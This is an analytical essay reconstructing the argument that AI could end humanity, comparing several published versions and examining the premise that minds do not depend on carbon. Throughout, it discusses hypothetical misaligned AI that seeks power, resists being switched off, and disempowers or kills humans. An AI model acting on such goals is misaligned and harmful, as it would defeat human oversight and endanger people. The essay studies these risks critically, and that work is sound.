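# The short argument for AI extinction risk, and its premise that minds do not depend on carbon

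## What the short argument says

Some philosophers and computer scientists believe that artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity, and a common argument for that belief takes only a few steps. The neuroscientist, philosopher and best-selling author Sam Harris (2016) gave a version of it at TEDSummit that June, in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* The talk has had more than six million views on TED's website. Harris said he found it very hard to see how progress in AI would not destroy us or lead us to destroy ourselves.

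### Harris's three assumptions

At the centre of the talk are three assumptions. Harris addressed them to listeners who doubt that superintelligence is possible, superintelligence being a system much more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Anyone who doubts it, he said, must find something wrong with one of these:

1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems.
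2. We will go on improving our intelligent machines.
3. Humans do not stand at the summit of intelligence, or anywhere near it.

To support the first premise, he pointed to the brain, which is made of atoms and thinks flexibly across many subjects, so matter can do that. To support the second, he pointed to the value of intelligence. People want to cure Alzheimer's disease and cancer, and to understand economies and the climate, so they will keep building better machines if they can. On his account, the speed of progress doesn't matter because any progress at all will eventually be enough.

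The third assumption he called the crucial insight. He drew a scale with a chicken at one end and the mathematician John von Neumann at the other, the rest of us somewhere in between, and said that the scale very likely runs on far past von Neumann. Speed alone would be enough to make the point. Electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no cleverer than a team of university researchers would get through roughly 20,000 years of human-level work in a week. (A million weeks is a little over 19,000 years, so the sum is about right, provided that thinking speeds up in step with the circuits.)

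The remark about speed is too loose, because continued progress is not quite enough. Improvements that shrink every year can go on forever without passing a given level, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on never exceeds one. Harris also needs progress not to level off somewhere below us. The third assumption doesn't supply that, since it is only that there is room above humans, not that our methods can reach it. If all three assumptions hold and progress does not level off, superintelligence follows, "unless we are interrupted", as he put it.

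### Superintelligence is not yet extinction

Sam Harris's three assumptions lead only to the conclusion that superintelligent AI is inevitable. Tucker Davey (2016) presents them this way in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, a summary of the talk written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks. Harris ended by saying that we are building "some sort of god" and had better make sure it is one we can live with, but the assumptions don't establish whether we can.

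A case in Harris's own talk proves the point. He asked the audience to imagine that engineers built a superintelligent machine that behaved exactly as they intended on the first try. All three assumptions are true in that story, and the machine harms nobody of its own accord. Harris was still worried, because a few people might keep the wealth while others starved, or a rival state might go to war over a rumour of such a machine. Those dangers come from people with a powerful tool, and they deserve separate treatment from the danger of machines whose aims conflict with ours.

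Harris briefly gave the basis for that second worry earlier in the talk. His concern was that we will build machines so much more competent than we are that "the slightest divergence" between their goals and ours could destroy us. He compared this to how people treat ants. People don't hate ants, and sometimes take care to step over them on the pavement, but they destroy ants without a second thought when they are in the way of a new building. Harris said machines could one day treat humans with the same disregard, whether or not the machines are conscious.

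The ant comparison shows that a machine would not have to become malevolent to be dangerous, since indifference plus a conflict over something concrete would be enough. It doesn't show that machines will have goals at all, or that humans would be in their way. Builders also destroy only the colony under the foundations, and ants as a kind survive. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith pointed out a further difference, using chimpanzees instead of ants. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that produced humans, whereas humans will control much of the process that produces AI. Carlsmith called arguments from the human position among the species suggestive but far from airtight, which seems a fair verdict on the ant comparison too.

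Harris argued for his three assumptions, but he only asserted and illustrated the further premises that lead from a superintelligent machine to human extinction. Much of the later dispute is about those further premises. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) began her outline of the case she was criticising with "If superhuman AI systems are built", the point where Harris's three assumptions end.

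### The five steps

With the missing premises written in, the argument has five steps:

1. Substrate: nothing that lets brains think and pursue goals is confined to carbon-based tissue.
2. Capability: people can build machines more capable than humans, and will.
3. Motivation: some of those machines will pursue goals in the world.
4. Divergence: people cannot reliably make those goals include human survival.
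5. Conflict: machines with such goals would disempower or kill us.

Therefore AI poses a substantial risk of ending humanity or of taking its future out of its hands.

These five steps are a reconstruction. Neither Harris nor anyone else numbered the claims this way, and other authors divide the argument in different places. From here on, "the short argument" means these five steps.

Step 1 is the substrate premise. A substrate is the physical material in which a mind or computation takes place, such as neurons or silicon chips. A system is goal-directed if it chooses actions because they lead towards some outcome, and adjusts them when obstacles arise. This includes chess programs as well as people, so step 3 adds "in the world". A machine is misaligned if it has goals that its developers did not intend or that are undesirable for humans. Steps 4 and 5 rely largely on two theses from Nick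 Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will find the same means useful, such as survival and resources.

Step 1 is deliberately weaker than Harris's first assumption. Harris assumed that intelligence is information processing, while step 1 is only the claim that minds do not depend on carbon. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) pointed out in *The Singularity* that an artificial system need not be a computer in the ordinary sense. If brains turned out to rely on some quantum process that no algorithm captures, engineers might build a device that uses the same process. A person who thinks Harris is wrong about information processing can therefore still accept step 1. The starting point is so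 modest that the first premise listed in Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, a sceptic's talk, is that thinking minds exist.

Step 1 also does not require that a machine feel anything. Chalmers set that question aside by measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour, on the ground that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. Harris did the same with the phrase "whether they're conscious or not". This is sensible, because what a machine could do to us depends on its behaviour. But "think" and "pursue goals" must then keep their behavioural sense throughout the argument, including at step 3, where talk of machines wanting things can easily imply more than behaviour.

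### From "can" to "will"

The substrate premise is about what is possible. If it is true, it was true before computers existed, and it will stay true even if nobody builds another one. Step 2 goes further in two ways.

The short argument is about AI that is "more capable" than humans. The existence of human brains proves that matter can think as well as a human does, but not that anything can think better. That claim needs a separate reason, such as those Harris gave when he cited von Neumann and the speed of circuits.

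The word "will" in the short argument is also a forecast about what people choose to do. Carlsmith wrote more cautiously that at some point, absent catastrophe or deliberate choice, humans will probably be in a position to create agents that rival or exceed them, "if we so choose". Chalmers also qualified every premise of his argument with "absent defeaters". By a defeater he meant anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, and he named disasters, disinclination and active prevention.

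Harris's serious examples of what could stop progress for good were a nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid. He left out disinclination and prevention, which the previous list includes, and said outright that the train has left the station and has no brake. He may have been right, but this is a claim about economics and politics, and no fact about neurons or silicon bears on it. Someone could accept the substrate premise and still think that governments will forbid the dangerous machines, or accept both "can" and "will" but think the "will" is centuries away. Chalmers allowed "within centuries" for the arrival of human-level AI, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

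The claim that people "will" build the machines is also the only part of the argument that might become false because people believe the conclusion. If enough people believed it, they might decide not to build the machines, and many who make the argument would welcome that.

### Valid, sound, and only probable

An argument is valid if its premises could not all be true while its conclusion is false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the example that all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time machine, and therefore all toasters are time machines. This argument is valid but unsound, because its premises are false. The entry also cautions that a flaw in an argument does not show its conclusion to be false, which people forget in disputes about AI.

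The short argument is valid only if its steps are all about the same machines. If the machines more capable than humans had no goals of their own, and the machines with goals were rather dim, nothing alarming would follow. This is why step 3 reads "some of those machines". *It's not Intelligence* (2016), a post on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities replying to Harris's talk, challenges the link between capability and goals. It argues that agency, computational speed and original imagination are separable, so an AI with agency need not have the other two. And if machines without agency can supply speed and imagination, humans can use those machines too, and AIs that rebel have no natural advantage.

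The reply is logically correct, and it shows why the argument needs a separate step about motivation. But it is less convincing as reassurance. Developers may still combine two capacities that can exist separately, and people with clever tools may or may not be a match for a machine that has the same tools built in.

Even if all five steps are true, they establish only a risk of extinction, because the wording is that "some" machines will pursue goals and that people cannot "reliably" shape them. An unreliable method may still work this time. The estimated size of the risk depends on how confident one is in each step. Carlsmith split his version into six premises, gave each a rough probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and arrived in 2021 at about a 5 per cent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. In May 2022 he raised that to more than 10 per cent. He described the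 original estimate as highly unstable, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. As his figures illustrate, a person can accept the short argument and still expect that humanity will probably be fine, much as a homeowner can insure against a fire that she doesn't expect. To reject the argument, one has to claim that the risk is very small, which is harder than claiming that some step might fail.

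### Extinction and disempowerment

Most of the literature starts from the definition of existential risk in Bostrom's 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. An existential risk is a risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out early, or that it permanently loses most of its potential to develop in a desirable way. Bostrom divides these risks into four classes, the first of which is human extinction. In the other three, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, reaches it in a form that is flawed beyond repair, or reaches it with good prospects and later ruins them.

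Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gave examples of what a definition limited to extinction would miss. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation might never emerge again. A totalitarian regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the world. Humanity would survive in both cases, but either outcome might be about as bad as extinction.

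Bostrom counted all intelligent life that originates on Earth as "humanity", which could include machines that replaced us. Greaves accepted that if another kind of entity, including AI, replaces Homo sapiens, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, so long as the successors have the intelligence and sentience that made humans matter. In the short argument, "extinction" means the death of all human beings. A reader who would welcome machine successors can therefore accept all five steps and disagree only about how bad that outcome would be.

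Disempowerment is humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, with or without extinction. The first five premises of Carlsmith's argument lead to disempowerment, and he needed a sixth to say that it would be an existential catastrophe. He was concerned about humans losing power to systems that had escaped their control, and did not assume that humans should always keep power. Step 5 of the short argument has an "or" in it because disempowerment can happen without extinction. Machines that took charge of the planet and left people alive, fed and powerless would satisfy the step. Concluding that humans would go extinct requires a further reason why the machines would kill people who could no longer stop them.

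## Published short versions compared

Believers and critics have both published short versions of the argument, ranging from a single sentence to sixteen numbered lines. The versions differ in where they start and in how bad an outcome they conclude with.

### One-liners for a prize

In spring 2022 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, ran an AI Safety Arguments Competition with $20,000 in prizes. Entrants could submit paragraphs of any length or one-liners of at most 25 words, written for policymakers, technology executives or machine-learning researchers. They could also submit other people's words if they credited the source. The rules barred misleading arguments, and the organisers promised to judge entries on soundness as well as effect.

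A 25-word version has room for about one of the five steps. One entrant submitted a line from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." This is the instrumental convergence thesis applied to survival, and it belongs to step 5. The listener has to supply the rest of the argument, including why anyone would build a machine able to resist being switched off.

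When the organisers announced the contest, one reader complained that it offered prizes for convincing arguments, whether or not they were true, and only for one side of the question. That is a fair caution about the results, because a list of winners is evidence of what the judges expected to persuade people and very weak evidence that AI is dangerous.

The organisers received more than 800 submissions, many of them from existing work. Twenty-nine volunteers made a selection, the organisers' team reviewed it and checked the facts, and the Center for AI Safety published roughly the top tenth in August 2022. It described the collection as "points to riff on in other work" and asked people who planned to use the arguments on the public to get in touch first. When a reader wished for a ranking, the organisers replied that they had too little data to order the top 80 or so, and that the best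 argument depends on the audience. They had also tried sorting the entries into categories, but too many fitted several. It is hard to see how a ranking could have worked, because a line about coffee and a line about companies cutting corners are parts of the same argument and neither can replace the other.

### What Chalmers asked for

In spring 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers asked on Twitter for a canonical source for "the argument for AGI ruin", preferably one with explicit premises and a conclusion. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work.

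Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chalmers. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is the best-known defender of the view that AI will probably kill everyone. Jonathan Erhardt writes in *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers* (2023) that the two partly talked past each other. Chalmers asked several times how the considerations formed an argument, Yudkowsky pointed him to lists of considerations, and Chalmers eventually proposed a formulation himself.

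One of Yudkowsky's older lists shows why a list was not enough. He wrote it for Bryan Caplan, an economist who doubted the argument, and asked which of its statements Caplan would deny. The first statement combined the orthogonality thesis with the claims that AIs are not automatically nice and that moral internalism is false. Moral internalism is roughly the view that seeing what is right already gives one some motive to do it. In *So Far*, Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but he found the rest too full of jargon to judge and assumed that it all meant about the same thing. The claims are in fact different, because a person could think that moral judgements carry no motive of their own and still expect clever machines to turn out kind. Readers therefore can't give a clear yes or no to a premise that combines them.

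Two replies to Chalmers did have the form he wanted. Rob Bensinger's *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, published on 7 May 2023, has five premises, though Bensinger warned that the real case is not a deduction. He worked at MIRI but was speaking for himself. Erhardt followed on 12 May with a reply of sixteen numbered lines.

### Bensinger's five premises

Bensinger's argument is about "STEM-level AGI", STEM being science, technology, engineering and mathematics. By this he means AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences about as well as humans do. A particular system might still be poor at physics because it had never studied any, as many clever people are. In shortened form, the premises are:

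1. By default, STEM-level AGIs that understand their situation and do not value human survival for its own sake will want to kill all humans if they can.
2. By default, they will not value human survival for its own sake.
3. By default, developers will scale early STEM-level AGIs up until they understand their situation and could kill everyone.
4. If breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination are very unlikely to come first, then given premises 1 to 3, early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill all humans.
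5. Such breakthroughs are very unlikely to come first.

Bensinger concludes that early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill all humans. "Early" usually means within five years of its invention, which he dates to when a developer correctly sees that it could build such a system within a year.

Premise 4 is unusual because it states the rule for inferring the conclusion from the other premises. Including it makes the argument valid. A critic can still object that three strong defaults may not add up to "very likely", and Bensinger anticipated this. One of his replies was to stipulate that a "strong default" is one strong enough to make premise 4 true. This answers the objection, but it makes premises 1 to 3 harder to establish, since each now needs a default of that strength.

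He also doesn't state in any of his five premises that someone will invent STEM-level AGI. He assumes it in premise 5, which includes the phrase "before we invent".

Goals appear only in the supporting material, where Bensinger breaks premise 1 into smaller claims. The first is that STEM-level AGIs will have goals by default, in a very weak sense of "goal". A system has such goals if it steers towards outcomes, unlike a wasp that runs through a fixed reflex whatever the result. The system need not be conscious or have a model of its own aims, and its goals may change over time. A goal may also belong to several systems working together and to none of them alone. This broad definition makes the claim easier to accept, but the argument then depends more on the next claim, that killing us would be useful to systems with such goals.

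Bensinger focused on human survival because he guessed that Chalmers wanted an argument whose importance ordinary readers would see at once. He himself worried more that the machines would create nothing of value in our place.

### Erhardt's sixteen lines, one by one

Erhardt used two technical terms. A utility function gives every outcome a score, and an agent that has one acts to bring about the highest score it can. Gradient descent is the standard method of training neural networks, in which a program adjusts the network's numbers in many small steps, each of which reduces the error a little. His lines, again shortened, run as follows:

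1. Giving a powerful AI a utility function moves the world a long way towards what scores highest on it.
2. If we fail at alignment, we give a powerful AI a utility function hostile to human values.
3. So if we fail at alignment, the world moves a long way towards being hostile to human values.
4. Most possible utility functions are hostile to human values.
5. If most are hostile, an unreliable way of picking one will most likely pick a hostile one.
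6. So an unreliable process will most likely give an AI a hostile utility function.
7. We will use gradient descent to give AIs utility functions.
8. Gradient descent is an unreliable process for doing so.
9. So we will most likely give AI a hostile utility function.
10. How far an agent can satisfy a utility function typically depends on the resources that go into it.
11. Resources are limited.
12. So there are typically trade-offs between any two different utility functions.
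13. So most possible utility functions are hostile to human values.
14. Natural selection was unreliable at this task: instead of the goal of spreading our genes, it gave us various stand-ins for that goal.
15. Gradient descent is similar to natural selection.
16. So gradient descent is an unreliable process.

Lines 10 to 13 support line 4, and lines 14 to 16 support line 8. Erhardt noted that not all of these inferences are deductively valid and invited improvements, so he had allowed for the gaps described below.

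Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2 if we add the harmless definition that a "hostile" utility function is one whose high-scoring worlds are bad by human values. Line 6 follows from lines 4 and 5. Line 9 follows from lines 6, 7 and 8 if gradient descent gives AIs utility functions at all. Line 7 contains all of step 3 of the short argument, the claim that machines will pursue goals, though it reads like a remark about engineering.

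Erhardt's main argument stops after line 9. By then he has shown what happens if we fail at alignment, and that we will most likely give AI a hostile utility function, but he never concludes that the world will probably go badly. Line 1 is about powerful AI, while line 9 is about AI of any kind, so that conclusion also needs the premise that at least some of the AIs with hostile utility functions will be powerful. This premise is step 2 of the short argument, and it is missing from the sixteen lines.

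The gap between lines 12 and 13 is more serious. Line 13 follows if utility functions count as hostile whenever they compete for resources, and if human values can be treated as another utility function. But in that sense, a man who wants a larger garden is hostile to a neighbour who wants a larger garage. Line 3 sounds alarming only if "hostile" means something much worse. To keep one meaning throughout, Erhardt would need to add the premise that a powerful AI's competition for resources would leave humans with little or nothing.

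Lines 14 to 16 are an argument from analogy, as Erhardt himself suggested in a query beside them. Two processes can be similar without sharing a particular fault. The missing premise is that gradient descent shares whatever feature made natural selection unreliable.

None of the sixteen lines mentions death or loss of control. The worst outcome in them is a world hostile to human values, which might include either.

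### Carlsmith and Dung

The exchange produced no canonical version. Seven months later Matthew Barnett (2023), in *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, was still looking for one. ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, and "x-risk" is existential risk.) Barnett disagreed with the standard argument on so many points that he couldn't tell which ones mattered to other people, so he wanted an existing text to reply to.

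Among philosophers, Joseph Carlsmith's six premises have come closest to filling that gap. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls them a leading formulation and gives each a label. They concern what will happen by 2070:

1. Possibility: it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and agentic in the relevant sense.
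2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Alignment Difficulty: aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Power-Seeking: some such misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. Disempowerment: this problem will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity.
6. Catastrophe: that disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

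Thorstad restated Carlsmith's conditional premises as plain assertions, which are simpler to read but change the argument's logic. Premises 5 and 6 together now entail a catastrophe, so the first four are no longer needed for validity and become reasons for believing the fifth. In Carlsmith's own version, all the premises are needed for validity, because each later premise is conditional on the ones before it.

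The philosopher Leonard Dung, whose 2024 paper Thorstad cites as a related presentation, kept the conditionals and moved the date to 2100. His first premise is that by then humanity will be able to build AI that can permanently disempower it. He then argues that if people can build such AI, they will; if they build it, some of it will be misaligned; if some is misaligned, some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity; and if it tries, it will succeed. He concludes that humanity will be permanently disempowered by 2100. The argument is deductively valid as it stands, and each of the five premises is necessary.

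The fifth premise, the last conditional, is the safest, although it sounds the boldest. This is because of how Dung defines "capable". In his sense an AI is capable of something only if it would succeed whenever it tried, as Magnus Carlsen is capable of beating an ordinary player at chess. This definition makes the fifth premise very nearly true by definition, but the first premise now requires a machine that would certainly win. A reader who thinks that an AI revolt might fail should therefore object to the first premise, even though it appears to be only about what engineers can build.

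### Three versions in three or four steps

Grace based her outline, which has three conditional claims, on many conversations with people who work on AI risk. If people build superhuman AI, any given system is likely to be goal-directed. If they build goal-directed superhuman systems, the outcomes those systems aim for will probably be about as bad as an empty universe by human standards. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because machines would take control of it, either rapidly or by slowly gathering power and resources.

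The third part does not quite follow from the second. Suppose that each system has a 70 per cent chance of having bad goals. If developers trained every system in the same way, the systems might all turn out well or all turn out badly, in which case there would be a 30 per cent chance that none had bad goals. So the claim that each system is probably bad does not imply that most are bad, unless the systems differ enough for their chances to average out.

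*The Basic Case For Doom*, a blog post written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, argues in four steps that we will build superintelligent AI, that it will be agent-like and have long-term goals, that we won't be able to align it, and that an unaligned agentic AI will kill everyone or do something similarly bad. The author asks readers whether each step seems ridiculous.

These steps also contain a small gap, because a machine we are unable to align might still have decent goals by luck. The author fills the gap below the list by claiming that only a tiny portion of possible aims, taken to their limit, would involve keeping humans around. That claim is at least as contestable as any of the four steps and ought to be numbered with them. Still, the author concludes only that there is a non-trivial chance that AI kills everyone in the next few decades, puts that chance at about 6 per cent,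 and would bet on our survival.

An essay from early 2026 also has four steps, but the fourth is the conclusion. The first is that the largest technology companies are building intelligences that will surpass humans at almost all economically and militarily important tasks. The second is that many of these will be goal-seeking minds that act in the real world. The third is that we can't specify what they will want or verify what they will do, only shape them and hope. The fourth is "This can all end very badly." The reasons come in the essay's explanation of that line. Superhuman machines might kill people as a precaution, for example to stop them from building rival machines, or as a side effect of a large project, such as cooling the planet so that data centres run better.

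### The versions beside the five steps

In the table, "stated" means a step is among a version's numbered or headline claims, and "tacit" means a reader has to supply it or find it in the supporting discussion. The last row is a sceptic's 2016 reconstruction of Nick Bostrom's argument.

| Version | 1. Substrate | 2. Capability | 3. Motivation | 4. Divergence | 5. Conflict | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
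| Bensinger | tacit | partly: the invention is tacit | tacit | stated | stated | extinction, very likely |
| Erhardt | tacit | tacit | partly, in line 7 | stated | partly, in lines 1 and 10–13 | danger: a world hostile to human values |
| Carlsmith | tacit | stated | stated | stated | stated | disempowerment, as an existential catastrophe |
| Dung | tacit | stated | partly, in premise 4 | stated | stated | disempowerment by 2100 |
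| Grace | tacit | tacit: "if" people build it | stated | stated | stated | disempowerment, in a very bad future |
| *The Basic Case For Doom* | tacit | stated | stated | stated | stated | extinction or similar, a non-trivial chance |
| Essay of early 2026 | tacit | stated | stated | stated | tacit | danger: it "can" end very badly |
| Idle Words | stated | stated | tacit | tacit | tacit | disaster |

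All the versions from 2022 onwards leave out the substrate premise, some of them explicitly. *The Basic Case For Doom* says readers needn't think humans are "just fancy meat computers". The 2026 essay similarly says the danger does not depend on machines "truly thinking" in some special human way. Bensinger mentions the contrary view, that there is "something magical and special about human minds", only as one of several things that could defeat his third premise.

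Maciej Ceglowski, who writes Idle Words, divided the argument differently. His first premise is that thinking minds exist. His second is that the brain is an ordinary, though very complicated, arrangement of matter, which engineers with enough knowledge could imitate in electronics. He said this premise would be rejected by people who suspect, like the physicist Roger Penrose, that something extra happens in the brain at the quantum level, and by people who think a brain needs a soul. His third premise is that many kinds of mind are possible and that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. By analogy, a traveller who saw a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought that nothing could go faster, but a motorcycle can, and evolution had no direct way to produce one. The remaining premises are that computers can still become much smaller and faster, that an artificial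 mind would work at electronic speed, and that it would want to improve itself.

Ceglowski mentions goals only in that last premise and gives them no premise of their own. The claim that the machine's values would be bad for us comes after the list, where he remarks that these imagined AIs are evil by default, as an alien plant would probably be poisonous by default. A defender of the argument could fairly complain that he gave six premises to how a superintelligence might arise and none to why it would harm anyone. But Sam Harris's talk of the same year has the same imbalance, so Ceglowski did not invent it.

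The later authors seem to have left out the brain because they had a more direct reason to expect capable machines. Dung relies on scaling laws, which are measured regularities in how language models improve as developers increase their size, data and computing power. *The Basic Case For Doom* relies on the improvement from GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, to GPT-5. The 2026 essay adds the companies' declared aims and budgets. In 2016, the brain was a natural example because nothing else could already think flexibly.

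The omission does not weaken the argument's logic. If people will build a machine that outperforms humans, then such a machine is possible, so anyone who accepts step 2 has already accepted step 1 in its behavioural sense. (A machine made of living tissue would be an exception, but Dung rules that out by defining AI as something not composed of cells.) However, a reader who thinks that only brains can do what brains do will still reject Carlsmith's Possibility or Dung's first premise, and may get a reply about computing budgets that does not address that doubt.

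### An argument without goals

*A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* omits steps 3 to 5 and has two premises. The first is that AI is likely to change every aspect of life on Earth more than anything has since our species began, and to do so in a short time. The second is that rapid, dramatic change is difficult to steer precisely, particularly when the technology is new and powerful parties want different things. The conclusion is that the change may be extremely bad for human flourishing. The powerful parties include AIs as well as nations, companies and individuals, but the argument would still work if AIs were left out.

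The author thinks that most arguments for extinction risk assume far too much, and prefers to stay agnostic about where the danger would come from. The argument therefore avoids much of the criticism that the other versions attract. Showing that machines will never have goals of their own would not refute it, since people could steer the change badly by themselves.

The protection has two drawbacks. The first premise is a more extreme forecast than anything in Carlsmith's list, because it covers every aspect of life and ranks AI above farming, writing and industry combined. The conclusion is also very weak. Industrialisation was rapid and nobody steered it precisely, yet it left most people far better off, so the difficulty of steering a change doesn't show how likely a bad outcome is. The author accepts this and claims only that a bad outcome is possible, which the author thinks should be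 enough to act on.

The argument also gives little guidance about what to do. If the danger is that machines will acquire the wrong goals, researchers can study how machines acquire goals. The advice that follows from rapid change alone is broader: competent governments, a deep understanding of the technology, peace, the rule of law, and the chance for AIs to make mutually beneficial trade agreements with us.

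## Why the material of a mind might not matter

Figures about computing budgets won't persuade a reader who thinks that only brains can do what brains do. That reader needs the older arguments about brains, animals and chips, which support claims of very different strength. It is easy to prove a weak claim about minds and then argue as if a strong one had been proved.

### Three claims

The possibility claim, the weakest of the three, is that some system not based on carbon could do what brains do. It would be true even if people could never build such a system. The hardware claim is that people can build silicon hardware that could do what brains do. The consciousness claim is that a silicon system that did so would also be conscious, meaning it would have experiences.

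As worded, step 1 of the short argument is only the possibility claim. But step 2 has people building the machines, so the argument as a whole needs the hardware claim. (If the chips had to contain something other than silicon, the argument would survive as long as people could manufacture them, though its defenders could no longer point to the existing chip industry.)

The argument requires only that intelligence and goal pursuit do not depend on carbon, and makes no such requirement of consciousness. The premise is easier to grant for goal pursuit, since even a chess program counts as goal-directed. The philosopher John Searle denied that running a program is enough for understanding, but a machine that lacked understanding in his sense could still plan better than we do.

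A forum exchange about AI risk shows how easily people confuse these claims. One commenter suggested that the material of a machine would, over the long run, shape its "intentionality". Someone the commenter calls Rob, almost certainly the Rob Bensinger of the five premises, took this for Searle's view and called it silly, because he knew of "no reasonable argument for thinking carbon differs from silicon on this dimension". By "this dimension" he meant reasoning. He wrote that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, will beat you even if you insist that it doesn't understand the game. He added that Searle's point is no reason for pessimism either, since a friendly AI without real understanding could do just as much good.

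The commenter replied that by "intentionality" they had only meant ordinary intentions, and that they were arguing a different physical basis would lead to different drives. This claim is about step 4, and it assumes that a silicon system can have intentions.

### What brains prove

The simplest argument for the premise that minds do not depend on carbon is Sam Harris's point about the brain, which is an existence proof that matter can produce a mind. That much is hard to fault, but the brain is carbon-based tissue, and extending the argument to other materials requires an extra assumption.

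The existence of brains removes one reason for calling thinking machines impossible, but it supports the case for silicon only if thinking is more like flying than like being wood. Birds show that something heavier than air can fly, and engineers have achieved the same thing with aluminium. The existence of trees, however, gives no reason to believe that engineers could make wood out of aluminium. In the behavioural sense of "think", thinking is surely more like flying, because it is something a system does rather than what the system is made of. Even so, flight requires suitable materials, which wet sand is not, and the existence of brains doesn't show which materials would be suitable for thinking.

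The existence proof also assumes that brains think by physical means alone. Chalmers considered a strong form of dualism that denies this, holding that something non-physical affects the brain and so helps to produce behaviour. He has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, but he saw little evidence for this kind. He also noted that people might be able to imitate or create even a non-physical process. He did not regard the matter as entirely settled, because so little is known about the brain. A reader who believes in such a process has a consistent reason to reject step 1.

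### Pain in people and octopuses

In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam offered evidence that minds do not depend on one kind of physical state. He was attacking the identity theory, which holds that every kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. In its usual example, pain is the firing of nerve fibres called C-fibres.

Many animals seem to feel pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* lists Putnam's examples as humans and other mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians, and molluscs such as the octopus. If pain is a single physical-chemical state, all these creatures must be in that state exactly when they are in pain. Putnam thought this almost certainly false because their nervous systems differ so much. The identity theorists claimed that every kind of mental state is a single physical-chemical state, so one mental state with different physical bases in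 different creatures would be enough to refute them.

Philosophers call this multiple realisation: physically different systems can have, or "realise", the same kind of mental state. In its standard form, Putnam's argument has two premises:

1. Distinct physical kinds can realise at least some mental kinds.
2. If distinct physical kinds can realise a mental kind, it is not identical to any one of them.

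It follows that at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind. The argument is valid, and for decades most philosophers of mind thought it was sound.

Many of them concluded that functionalism, the view that a state's causal role makes it the mental state it is, whatever it is made of, was true. Damage to the body causes pain, and pain causes the belief that one is in pain, the wish for it to stop, and crying out. On this view, any internal state with those causes and effects is pain. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor, two early defenders of the idea, compared mental states to mousetraps, which can also work in physically different ways.

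The hidden assumption is that the evidence from animals extends to minds made of other materials. Every creature on Putnam's list is carbon-based and has nerve cells. He also mentioned silicon androids and Martians full of green slime, but these were imagined cases, and the octopus is not evidence that such beings could have minds. Functionalism doesn't justify the assumption either. A functionalist can say that any system that fills the role of pain has pain, and still leave open whether a chip could ever fill that role.

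The short argument also doesn't depend on its defenders winning this debate. David Lewis replied to Putnam in 1969 that identity claims are always relative to a domain. "The winning lottery number is 03" and "the winning lottery number is 61" look inconsistent until one adds "this week" and "last week". Similarly, pain might be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs, and the identity theory would still hold within each kind of creature. Someone who agrees with Lewis can accept that planning is a different physical state in a machine, with the same effects on the world. Putnam's turn against functionalism in the 1980s doesn't matter much to the argument either. He now objected that systems in different computational states can share a mental state, which makes minds even less dependent on a particular mechanism.

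### The case against multiple realisation

The philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1997), and in a longer paper with the same title (1999), that Putnam's premise looks plausible only when it isn't examined closely. They looked at how neuroscientists divide up brains. Korbinian Brodmann, whose 1909 map of 47 areas in the human brain is still in use, compared 55 species from 11 orders of mammals and gave matching areas the same numbers. Later researchers distinguished 32 visual areas in macaque monkeys, assuming the results would apply to people. Brain scanning also relies on similarity between brains. Researchers fit scans from different people onto a common brain and average them, and if the same mental task used quite different parts in each person, the averaged scan would show nothing.

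Bechtel and Mundale argued that Putnam described minds in less detail than brains. He counted a hungry human and a hungry octopus as being in the same mental state, but treated any difference between their brains as a difference in brain state. If we describe both minds and brains coarsely, the human and octopus brains may be in the same state too. If we describe both in fine detail, human and octopus hunger are different, because the two animals look for different food in different ways. Either way, mental states and brain states match up one to one.

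This is a good point about Putnam's examples, but several philosophers have questioned the evidence from brain mapping. Lawrence Shapiro, himself a critic of multiple realisation, objected that Bechtel and Mundale compared only structures that species had inherited from common ancestors. A better test would compare different brains that support similar abilities. Kenneth Aizawa argued that multiple realisation doesn't prevent anyone from comparing brains across species. Carrie Figdor pointed to scanning studies in which the same task activates different brain areas in different people, or in the same person at different times.

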